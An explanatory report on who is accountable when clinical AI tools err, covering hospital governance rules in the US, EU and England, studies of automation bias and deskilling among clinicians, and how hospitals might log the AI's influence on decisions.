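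Some harm takes years to appear, and a hospital can't wait that long to discover a fault. It needs quick measures, such as the monthly sample, as well as the slow ones that matter most to patients. Researchers in Sweden's MASAI screening trial, for example, had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening round and the next. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with ordinary double reading, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

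A hospital that sets a limit at which it will switch off an AI tool also needs a plan for working without it. If a department has cut its staff because the AI saves work, it may be unable to switch the tool off, which would make the limit meaningless. Other signs of neglect are a dashboard nobody has opened since the launch, nurses who have silenced an alert themselves, and a limit that managers raise each time the tool reaches it.

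### What the American, European and English rules ask

In the United States, the main guidance for hospitals is voluntary. The Joint Commission, the country's main hospital accreditor, issued it on 17 September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, lists requirements including governance by a mix of clinicians, managers and technical staff, tests on local data, continuous monitoring, regular bias audits, role-specific training and confidential reporting of safety events. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* adds that hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a tool and identify who is responsible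 for monitoring it.

The Joint Commission had not made the guidance a condition of accreditation when Palmieri and colleagues wrote. In June 2026 it launched a voluntary certification, and the following month Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, announced in *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that it was the first in the country to earn it. The programme does not validate individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certificate is evidence that a hospital has procedures, but a patient or judge would still need to ask whether anyone followed them for a particular alert.

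Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will bind hospitals as deployers once the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions of the company that provides the system and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Where a hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think normal use could endanger people's health, it must suspend the system and inform the company and the authorities. The article leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources, and although it requires "support" for the people who oversee the system, it does not specify how much time a radiologist should have for the task.

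NHS England treats two older safety standards for health software as mandatory. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. Each organisation must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician with suitable training. Each must also keep a hazard log of what could go wrong and how to control it, and explain in a written safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable.

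The two standards are useful because they show which work falls to the manufacturer and which to the hospital. For the sepsis alert, both logs might include the hazard that staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance. To control it, the manufacturer would display a notice when an input is missing, and the hospital would take regular observations of every patient whether or not an alert has fired. If the manufacturer relies on "the clinician will check the output" in its log, the hospital's safety officer has to ask whether clinicians on that ward have time to check. The standards' weakness is that they cover health software in general, so somebody has to think of adding automation bias to the log.

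| | Joint Commission and CHAI | AI Act, Article 26 | DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Binding, once the duties apply | Mandatory in the NHS in England |
| Before use | Test on local data | Follow instructions; check input data under the hospital's control | Assess the hazards of local use |
| People | Mixed governance group that reports to the board | Competent overseers with authority and support | Clinical Safety Officer |
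| During use | Continuous monitoring, scaled to risk | Monitoring and logs | Updated hazard log and safety case |

### Whether small hospitals can do all this

Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. A small hospital may have neither the money nor the expertise for an independent audit, so it is likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor. They cite research showing that 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally and only 44% had tested it for bias. They also question whether thousands of hospitals should repeat the same work. A hospital can rely on a state licence instead of re-examining every doctor's basic competence, but no agency licenses AI in this way.

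One reply is that the duties should grow with the risk. A hospital that uses AI only to draft letters doesn't need the monitoring that a sepsis alert requires, and the American guidance allows for this. Another is that small hospitals can share the work or pay someone else to do it. Fierce Healthcare reports that the guidance lets hospitals hire outside firms to do the monitoring, including the company that supplies their record system. That is practical, but if the same company made the AI, it would be monitoring its own product.

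A central body could do much of the testing once for all hospitals, and CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to do this. According to Palmieri and colleagues, the Biden administration supported that approach and the Trump administration opposes it, and the concern is that a coalition with so many industry members could favour the dominant vendors. The comparison with doctors' licences is also limited, because a competent doctor mostly stays competent when she changes hospitals, while a model can fail because one hospital's laboratory renames a blood test, which a national laboratory would not notice.

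Some local work therefore remains, but the most useful parts require fairly few resources. A hospital of 80 beds can name a responsible person, write down a limit for when to stop using an alert, and check the alert against its next 50 sepsis cases. That check would reveal a failure as large as the one in Michigan, but the hospital has to depend on the vendor or a shared laboratory to detect a subtle bias against a small group of patients.

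A hospital that can't manage even this much should avoid high-risk AI unless going without it would be worse for patients. A rural hospital with no radiologist at night, for example, may do better with an imperfect tool than with a tired generalist reading scans alone. It can reasonably use the tool if it tells its clinicians what hasn't been tested. Palmieri and colleagues expect that courts may take limited resources into account when they judge negligence. A large teaching hospital can't use that excuse if it has a department of statisticians and never asked them to check.

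## What clinicians are expected to do

The company and the hospital make most of the choices that will influence a clinician before she sees an output. She still decides what happens to her patient, and she can learn things about the patient that the software never received. Professional bodies expect her to use this knowledge every time. Experiments suggest that she will sometimes fail even when she tries, and she has no way to find some faults.

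### One decision, step by step

Suppose an emergency doctor sees a 34-year-old woman who is breathless and has a sharp pain in her chest. The hospital's software estimates her risk of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung that can kill within hours. It displays a risk of 2% and the words "imaging not recommended".

Before her shift, a doctor should know what the tool predicts, which patients the hospital tested it on and which records it uses. She might learn from a one-page notice that the hospital tested it on adults in the emergency department and that it uses only the hospital's own records. She can't judge the model's quality from this, but she can tell when a patient is unlike those in the test or has relevant records elsewhere.

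She then forms her own view, which can be rough, even if the hospital hasn't set up a read-first workflow. She asks about recent illnesses and learns that a private clinic operated on the patient's knee three weeks ago. Surgery makes a clot more likely, and nothing else explains the symptoms as well, so the doctor thinks an embolism is the most likely cause.

Her view now conflicts with the output, so she looks for the source of the disagreement, because neither the software's good record nor her being the doctor would tell her which of them is right. The screen lists the factors behind the estimate, and the entry for recent surgery is "none". If the operation had been on the list, she would have had more reason to doubt herself and ask a colleague.

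Next she looks for evidence that could settle the matter. A blood test called D-dimer can help rule out a clot in a low-risk patient, but surgery also raises D-dimer levels, so the test would probably be of little use here. A CT scan of the lung arteries would be much more informative, so she orders one. The deciding evidence should come from outside the tool. Asking a language model whether it is sure, for example, would only give her more output from the same source.

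The patient has a reason to know about the software, because the scan involves radiation and the software advised against it. The doctor explains that the estimate left out the knee operation and that she recommends the scan. Afterwards she reports the omission to the person responsible for the tool. The next patient who had an operation elsewhere may see a doctor who doesn't ask about it, and then only the report would protect him.

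The doctor's decision was sound even if the scan turns out to be clear. It would also have been hard to fault her for relying on the 2% if the patient had denied any recent surgery when asked.

These steps are easier to skip when the clinician and the output agree, but agreement means little if both rest on the same incomplete record. In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a discharge algorithm that sends a patient home for physiotherapy although he can't walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. A doctor who read only the same record might well agree with the algorithm, because she would have to ask the patient where he lives to learn about the stairs.

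### How far vigilance can succeed

No clinician can fully check every output. If a tool is wrong once in 100 outputs and a full check takes five minutes, a clinician would spend more than eight hours checking for each wrong output she found. She has to choose which outputs to check, and often has to guess where a check is worth the time.

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of how well doctors who have studied AI avoid automation bias. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual references and choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

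In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly gave 22 physicians the model's unaltered recommendations. The other 22 physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from then scored it on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

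| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the harm, because both groups received good advice in three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, compared with 90.5% in the other group. By this rough calculation, the flawed advice led physicians to miss nearly a third of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

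The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. It also included no untrained physicians, so the course may have helped somewhat. But some conditions favoured vigilance. The physicians had about 12 minutes per case, and advice that was wrong half the time should have made them suspicious. A hospital that relies on a similar course as its main protection is therefore taking a serious risk.

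Clinicians may also not know when AI has misled them. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which AI made clinicians faster and more accurate overall, but nearly half of the errors they made while using it were linked to its misleading influence. In interviews afterwards, all the clinicians denied that it had misled them. A doctor's sincere claim that she always checks the AI's output is therefore weak evidence that her checks work.

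After studying training, the team in Pakistan turned to how advice is presented to physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was again deliberately wrong in three cases. Half of the physicians also received a nudge meant to help them match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. If such nudges prove useful, clinicians will depend on designers and hospitals to provide them.

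The case for overriding a tool also weakens as tools improve. Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) describes an opinion essay in the medical journal *JAMA* which argued that AI might be ready to outperform physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and recommending treatment. If a tool is right more often than the doctor, overriding it on a hunch will usually hurt the patient. The emergency doctor had better grounds than a hunch, because she knew a relevant fact that the software lacked.

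### The kind of accountability that helped

People may check more carefully if they know they will have to answer for their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Reliable instruments showed them what was happening.

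The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance, and others that they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not held accountable. Holding students accountable for other things, such as their response speed, did not bring the same benefit.

In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, telling the pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

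The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999. They concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people learn, before making a decision, that they will have to explain it, and when they do not know which answer their audience prefers. People also need to expect the audience to care about how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

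This may explain why Liu and Wu found no measurable benefit from telling physicians that they were fully responsible. Nobody was going to ask those physicians how they had reached their answers. A department could do better by choosing a few cases at random each week, before anyone knows the outcome, and asking the doctor what she first thought and what she checked. It should include cases where she agreed with the AI. Judging her mainly by how many patients she sees per hour would add the kind of accountability that did not help the students.

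None of these experiments involved real patients, and the strongest result comes from a test of students at a computer about 25 years ago. The weekly review is reasonable to try, but it may not work as well on a ward.

### What professional bodies demand, and what clinicians say

State medical boards license and can discipline doctors in the United States. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the boards' national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), holds physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI. It wants boards to hold physicians accountable for any harm that occurs, and to apply more scrutiny the closer a tool's work comes to practising medicine.

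The FSMB expects physicians to know how an AI tool was designed and what data it was trained on. They should be ready to explain why they followed its advice or departed from it. Following the advice without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. The FSMB also wants physicians to get a patient's consent before using an AI tool in the patient's care, and to tell the patient when and how they use it.

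The most useful of these demands is that clinicians give a reason for agreeing with an output, because accepting it then becomes a decision that needs support. The FSMB is less convincing on opaque systems. It accepts that a doctor can't explain every step but still expects a reasonable interpretation of how the system reached its output. With a large neural network, that interpretation may be little more than a guess. It would be more useful to ask the doctor what evidence, apart from the output, supported the decision.

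Holding the clinician accountable for any harm is also hard to reconcile with the idea that responsibility requires control and knowledge. The FSMB's position partly reflects the limits of medical boards' authority, since, as it acknowledges, boards regulate only the licensed physicians who use AI, not the tools themselves. Because the rules are written for the one party a board can discipline, they do not show that the company and the hospital have no duties.

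The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra), which works with national boards to register health professionals, takes a similar position in its 2024 guidance, *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*. Ahpra holds practitioners responsible for safe care whatever technology they use, and expects them to apply their own judgement to a tool's output even if the device regulator has approved the tool. But it sets a more realistic minimum for what they must know. Practitioners should at least review the product information on how the company trained and tested the tool, what it is for and where they should not use it. A busy doctor can do that if the company has supplied the information.

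The American position may change. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards. On 12 November 2026 the AMA and the FSMB released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI. The forum covered modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce (*AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*). The AMA's October framework ties accountability to each party's control and knowledge, while the FSMB's 2024 report begins with the physician.

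Clinicians seem to accept much of the responsibility, but uneasily. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 people at one NHS trust in the English Midlands, 28 of them clinicians. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients, yet they relied on AI and wondered who would be liable if a system malfunctioned. They found opaque models especially hard to trust in rare or complex cases. Participants wanted clearer regulation and closer collaboration between clinicians and developers.

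Only six of the 28 clinicians were doctors, and many of the others worked in laboratories, so the study can't show what British doctors in general think. Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki (2026) had similar findings in *Bridging perspectives*, a smaller Finnish study of four doctors and five AI experts. Both groups considered responsibility important for using AI successfully. The study also found that training was insufficient.

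Feeling liable could make a clinician check more carefully. It could also make her more likely to follow advice she disagrees with, as in the Shared CAIRE consultations. The interviews don't show which response is more common.

### What a clinician cannot check

Clinicians at the bedside often can't see the malfunctions that worried the NHS staff. The emergency doctor could notice the missing operation because the patient told her about it and the screen listed the inputs. In the sepsis case, the screen didn't show that results from a blood test had stopped arriving. The night doctor could have examined the patient, but she couldn't have diagnosed the software fault.

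Information about training data is even harder for clinicians to use. A company might disclose that 300 of its 60,000 training patients had kidney failure. This gives a doctor treating such a patient a reason for caution, but she can't tell from that number whether the model works for that patient. To find out, the company or the hospital would have to test the model on enough similar patients.

Companies also update their software, sometimes without telling the people who use it. Suppose an update makes an alert less sensitive, and the average number of alerts on one ward falls from ten a week to seven. A weekly count that averages ten typically varies by about three by chance, so the staff would have no reason to notice. Across 20 such wards, the weekly total would fall from 200 to 140. A total of 200 usually varies by about 14, so anyone who charted the hospital's alerts could see the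 drop within a week or two.

Janhonen and colleagues argue that software marketed as decision support can end up replacing the decision when no clinician could assess the factors behind a recommendation within a reasonable clinical time. That goes slightly too far, since a doctor can often check a recommendation against the patient's condition without tracing how the software produced it. But their argument is persuasive where the tool finds patterns that no examination would reveal, because a clinician's approval may then add little more than a signature.

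A fair standard for a clinician would depend on what other people have told her. She should read the notice that comes with a tool, use what she can learn from the patient and the screen, and rely less on the tool if nobody can answer a basic question about it. She should not have to discover a missing data feed or an unannounced update herself. But once the hospital has told staff that the sepsis alert is not receiving results from a blood test, a doctor who is still reassured when the alert doesn't go off cannot claim she was unaware of the problem.

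### Losing the skill to disagree

A clinician can usefully compare an AI's output with her own judgment only if that judgment is sound. The FSMB warns that over-reliance on AI can lead to dependence and loss of skill, but also that doctors who undervalue AI may deprive patients of its benefits.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they still performed without AI.

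With a fall of six percentage points, the doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients, probably because they had become less attentive or less practised when the AI was off. But the researchers didn't randomise doctors to use or avoid AI, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. The study also can't show whether the loss would continue or how quickly practice might reverse it.

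This loss matters when an AI system fails or a hospital has to switch it off. It also makes clinicians less able to check the AI while it is running, a role that the FSMB and Ahpra both give them.

Aviation has faced the same difficulty. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because it was concerned that constant use of automation could erode their skills. Doctors can't copy this practice directly, because patients may lose the benefit of the AI when their doctor works without it. Hospitals can avoid this loss by having doctors read some cases alone before they see the AI's output, or practise on old cases with known answers.

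A clinician should take part in unaided practice and seek help if her unaided results decline. She can't arrange this practice alone if the software shows its output automatically and her schedule has no spare hour. The hospital has to provide the time and measure unaided performance, and the software company has to let users hide the output. The AMA likewise holds that training and education must support physicians' responsibility for clinical judgement.

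### A trainee, a specialist and a doctor with no choice

A trainee is the least able to check an output against her own judgment. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers graded only about one in five images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. It would be unreasonable to expect a trainee to catch a subtle error that her seniors often miss, but she can be expected to attempt her own assessment and to say when she doesn't know. Her supervisor should hear that assessment before either of them looks at the output, so that he can tell whether she is learning medicine or just repeating what the software shows. If a hospital leaves her alone at night with a tool whose output she can't question, the hospital bears more of the responsibility for what she misses.

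A specialist should meet a higher standard of knowledge. She knows which diseases resemble each other, and she may be the first to notice that a tool does badly with a certain kind of patient, which she should report to the hospital. But her expertise does not necessarily make her more attentive. Janhonen and colleagues describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and argue that experts are no better protected from it than amateurs. Experiments on experience have somewhat more favorable results for experts, but not favorable enough to excuse them from the same checks.

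Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, reports that the FSMB's guidance holds doctors responsible even if the hospital supplies the AI. Yet the FSMB bases part of its case on choice: "Once a physician chooses to use AI, they accept responsibility" for responding appropriately to its recommendations. This reasoning doesn't fit a radiologist who has to use a tool because her hospital has built it into every scan she opens. She is still responsible for what she does with an output, just as she is for how she reads a laboratory result that somebody else ordered, but the hospital is responsible for the decision to expose her patients to the tool.

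According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA resolved on 9 November 2026 to campaign for legislation that would protect doctors from liability for not using an AI tool or for departing from its advice. The Russian news site Vesti.ru, citing Axios, reports that the AMA also wants institutions to be legally responsible if they require staff to use such systems.

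A right to refuse to use an AI tool would help a doctor who thinks it is unsafe for a particular patient, but it would do less for a radiologist who must read 60 scans in a session and can finish only by accepting most of the AI's suggestions. She should tell the hospital in writing which scans she can't check properly at that pace, so that administrators who keep the target can't claim they didn't know.

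## Recording how AI influenced a decision

A radiologist who warns her managers that she can't check every scan gives them a reason to look at her workload. They also need information about individual cases to find out how the AI affected her readings. Her final report doesn't show whether she examined the AI's mark or just accepted it. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for supervising AI that coordinates patients' care, notes that human review often leaves no structured account of the reviewer's reasons.

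### What to record and who records it

A record of how an AI system influenced a decision needs to include what the system showed, which version was running and when the output appeared. It also needs the clinician's view before she saw the output, her decision afterwards and her reasons for it. Software can log everything about the output automatically, but only the clinician can state her first view and her reasons. The hospital has to add what was actually wrong with the patient, which may take months to establish.

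| Item | How it gets into the record | Who is responsible for it |
|---|---|---|
| The output as displayed, including "no alert" | Automatic copy | Designer |
| Model version | Automatic | Designer |
| Alert threshold and other local settings | Automatic | Hospital |
| Input data, with the time each item arrived | Automatic | Designer for the log, hospital for the data feeds |
| Times of the output and the final decision | Automatic | Designer |
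| First view | Entered before the output appears | Clinician, if the hospital's workflow allows it |
| Final decision | Taken from the order or report | Clinician |
| Reason for keeping or changing the first view | One or two typed sentences | Clinician |
| Correct answer | Follow-up or independent review | Hospital |

The software needs to save the output itself, because the company may update the model, and a language model can answer the same question differently even if nothing has changed.

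The log should also cover the times when the system gave no alert. In the sepsis case, a log of alerts would have no entry for the man who lost his leg. An entry showing that the software had calculated a low risk at 02:40, without a recent blood test, would explain why there was no alert. Clinicians can't write down a first view every time the system gives no alert, so hospitals will have to study omission errors mainly through automatic logs and reviews of missed diagnoses.

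Wu and colleagues designed ClinGuard for tasks such as arranging a patient's move to a nursing facility, in which an AI proposes an action and a separate program checks it against the hospital's rules. ClinGuard saves the evidence used, the rules that applied, the alternatives considered, the checking program's verdict and the chain of people who confirmed the action. Before the AI proposes anything, ClinGuard also computes a hash of the input data, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. Reviewers can therefore judge the proposal by what was known at the time, and can detect whether someone later added a result that arrived at 03:10 to the data from 02:40.

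Each entry in the log also contains the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the function that computes the hash. If someone rewrites entry 50, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 51, which reveals the edit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the hashes can't by themselves stop someone with special access from deleting the most recent entries. A hospital could guard against that by sending the latest hash to an outside body every day. Wu and colleagues have demonstrated parts of the design on old patient records, not in live care, and claim no benefit to patients. Most hospitals could use a simpler log, as long as the people whose decisions it records can't edit it.

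Much of this material would only distract the next doctor who reads the notes. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Shah recommends keeping content that a clinician has reviewed in the medical record, putting drafts and advice under a separate retention policy, and storing logs and confidence scores in technical files. This division is sensible if all the files for a case carry the same number, because otherwise the hospital may be unable to match a note to its log.

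### Two sample entries

The two entries below are invented. The second uses the emergency patient whose knee operation was missing from the software's data.

| | Accepted output | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Man of 61, wrist X-ray after a fall: is there a fracture? | Woman of 34, breathless with chest pain: does she need a scan for a lung clot? |
| First view | 14:02, no fracture | 02:11, yes |
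| Output | 14:03, "fracture likely, 84%", one spot marked; version 3.2 | 02:12, "risk 2%, imaging not recommended"; recent surgery "none"; version 1.8 |
| Final decision | 14:05, fracture, splint applied | 02:16, CT scan ordered |
| Reason | "Looked again at the side view and saw a break at the marked spot. He is tender there." | "Knee operation three weeks ago at a private clinic, missing from the inputs." |

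The clinician types fewer than 20 words for each reason and makes one choice for the first view. The software supplies the rest. Both reasons mention evidence other than the AI's output, so a colleague could check them against the X-ray or the patient's history.

Sometimes a doctor follows the AI only because she trusts its judgement more than her own. She might write, "I still can't see a fracture, but the system is better than I am at these, so I have applied a splint and asked for a senior opinion." A hospital should welcome this entry, because it identifies a case where the doctor deferred to the AI. If managers criticise her for writing it, she will probably write "reviewed and agree" next time.

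### Why the first view matters

Suppose clinicians in Department A assess 1,000 scans for a finding that is either present or absent, and record a first view of each scan before seeing the AI's answer. The AI disagrees with the first view in 120 cases. Because only two answers are possible, exactly one is right each time. The AI is right in 80 cases and the clinician in 40. Department B has these same figures, but its clinicians respond differently to the disagreements.

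| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right (80 cases) | 60 (75%) | 40 (50%) |
| Switches to the AI's answer when the AI is wrong (40 cases) | 12 (30%) | 32 (80%) |
| Disagreements left at the end | 48 | 48 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 48 | 8 |

The net gain is the number of errors that the AI corrected minus the number of correct views that it spoiled. If Cᵣ is the number of cases in which the AI is right and the first view wrong, C_w the number in which the AI is wrong and the first view right, and sᵣ and s_w are the shares of those cases in which the clinician switches, then

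net gain = Cᵣ × sᵣ − C_w × s_w

This is 80 × 0.75 − 40 × 0.30 = 48 for Department A and 80 × 0.50 − 40 × 0.80 = 8 for Department B.

Agreement alone can't reveal automation bias. Each department overrides the AI 48 times, so a manager who sees only the final decisions would think that they use it equally well, even though clinicians in Department B follow the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

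The total number of switches doesn't reveal it either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, uses the rate at which people switched their answers as its main measure. In the invented example, clinicians in each department switch in 72 of 120 cases, or 60%, so a hospital has to calculate the rate separately for right and wrong AI outputs.

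Knowing the correct answers helps, but reviewers also need the clinician's first view. Suppose the clinician and the AI were both wrong in 30 of the 880 cases where they agreed from the start. Reviewers in Department A would then find 42 errors in which the final decision matched a wrong AI output. The AI changed the clinician's mind in only 12 of them. Without the first views, reviewers couldn't tell those 12 from the 30 in which the clinician was already wrong.

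The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study gave unaided estimates first, so the same calculation can be done with real data. The result is a net loss of nine correct estimates.

Recording the first view also means fewer scans need review. On a yes-or-no question, the AI rarely changes the answer of someone who already agrees with it, so an independent expert can estimate the net gain by reviewing only the 120 disagreements. She should judge each scan without knowing which answer was the AI's, or she may defer to it too.

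First views can still lead to overestimates of the AI's benefit. A clinician who knows that the AI will read the scan after her may look less carefully the first time and make more initial mistakes. When the AI corrects them, its net gain looks larger than it would against her best unaided work. Occasional sessions without AI would show whether this is happening.

### Added work

Record-keeping takes time away from patients. *For the Record*, published by CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's medical community, points out that clerical work already burdens physicians and that copying and pasting can bury critical details in bloated notes. Adding a paragraph about the AI to every chart could make these problems worse.

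Automatic logging removes most of the work of recording decisions, and hospitals can limit the rest by sampling. If explaining a decision takes 30 seconds, explaining all 1,000 scans would take more than eight hours. Explaining only the 120 disagreements and one in 20 of the 880 agreements, 164 cases in total, would take 82 minutes. The hospital could also ask for a first view on a random sample. A department that reads 5,000 scans a year and asks for a first view on a fifth of them would collect 1,000 cases within a year. The software should choose the cases, because clinicians who choose for themselves may avoid the difficult ones.

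Sampling is less useful for reviewing individual patients' cases. If a scan outside the sample leads to harm, there will be no record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's output. A hospital may therefore want to record clinicians' initial judgments every time for a few dangerous decisions, and accept gaps in the records for the rest.

### Reasons invented afterwards

People can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. The participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Similarly, a doctor who switched to an AI's answer because it sounded confident could sincerely write that she switched because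 she had looked again at the scan.

A hospital should ask clinicians what they looked at, not whether the AI influenced them. It can judge the AI's influence by comparing their first and final views. If a doctor writes that she compared the scan with last year's, the software can show whether she opened last year's scan before she decided. If she did, she had the evidence in front of her, though this doesn't prove that the comparison changed her mind.

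A reason that a clinician records before anyone knows the outcome deserves more trust than one added after a complaint. Clinicians sometimes have to treat the patient first and write later, so the software should accept late entries and mark them as late.

### Notes written for a court

CRICO's *Documentation Benchmark* reports, based on national malpractice claims data, that a clinician's defence often depends on what the notes include and omit. Doctors who know this have a motive to write their notes for a future judge. A template could add "I independently reviewed the AI output" to every chart, even when the doctor never read the output. The sentence would then be worthless as evidence of what the doctor did, and colleagues would learn to skip it.

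Timestamps are much harder to embellish, but many clinicians will see them as surveillance. They will have some justification, since a log that could show a doctor spent four minutes checking an output could also show that she accepted it in two seconds. The hospital should decide in advance who may see an individual's data and for what purpose. For routine monitoring, it can use department-wide figures. If nearly everyone accepts outputs within two seconds, workload is a more likely explanation than individual carelessness.

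Lawyers and insurers also worry about keeping too many records. Flynn, in the Epstein Becker Green article, accepts that prompts and confidence scores can help an audit, but warns that keeping too many creates its own litigation risk. The insurer ProAssurance, writing about AI that listens to consultations, advises medical practices to set retention rules for anything they leave out of the chart. It says that following these rules consistently avoids creating unnecessary evidence and should protect against accusations of spoliation, the improper destruction of evidence.

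This advice is meant to protect people who might be sued, and an injured patient has the opposite interest. A fixed deletion schedule is still fairer than deciding case by case, because staff can't pick out the embarrassing files to delete. But the hospital has to keep logs long enough for errors to come to light, and deletion should stop as soon as a patient complains or the hospital suspects harm. A hospital that deletes its logs early also loses the data it needs to find a fault in the AI.

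### The burden of justifying only overrides

Many forms require clinicians to give a reason for departing from the AI's recommendation but not for following it. Insurers' advice can be similarly one-sided. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a South African article about malpractice insurance, advises doctors to explain why they agreed or disagreed with the software, but its closing checklist calls for documenting only the disagreements.

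Requiring clinicians to explain why they disagree with the AI is meant to stop them from rejecting a good system on a whim, which can hurt patients. But it also makes agreement the easier choice when they are tired or unsure. Clinicians in Department A kept their own view in 48 of the 120 disagreements, and they were right in 28 of those 48. If the requirement made them give in on a quarter of the cases where they were right and a quarter of those where they were wrong, they would make 7 new mistakes and correct 5. Final agreement with the AI would rise from 95.2% to 96.4%, which a manager might mistake for an improvement.

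Legal incentives may also discourage doctors from overriding AI advice. A speaker on an Audioboom podcast describes a study with hypothetical jurors in which following the advice seemed to reduce a doctor's risk of liability. Such studies are only a rough guide to real trials, but a doctor who has heard of them has another reason not to override the AI.

The fairest remedy is to ask the clinician the same question whether or not she switches to the AI's answer. Whenever the AI's output differs from her first view, the software could ask, "What evidence settled this?" Switching would then save her no typing. She also couldn't avoid the question by entering the AI's answer as her first view, because she wouldn't have seen it yet. The software could also ask about a few randomly chosen cases of agreement, to cover the remaining errors, where both were wrong.

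When clinicians see the AI output from the start, the software cannot record an initial judgment for comparison. The hospital can instead ask clinicians to give reasons for a random sample of all decisions, wording the question the same way whether they accepted or overrode the output.

### Keeping the logs in Europe

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems but not an account of the clinician's reasoning. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record, throughout their lifetime, events that help people identify risks, monitor the product after its sale and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show the period of each use, the database searched, the data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The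 article has no comparable list for diagnostic systems, so a company could comply without providing a place to record a clinician's first view or her reasons.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires companies to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for hospitals. Other EU or national laws can change the period, particularly data protection law, which may limit how long a hospital can keep patient information.

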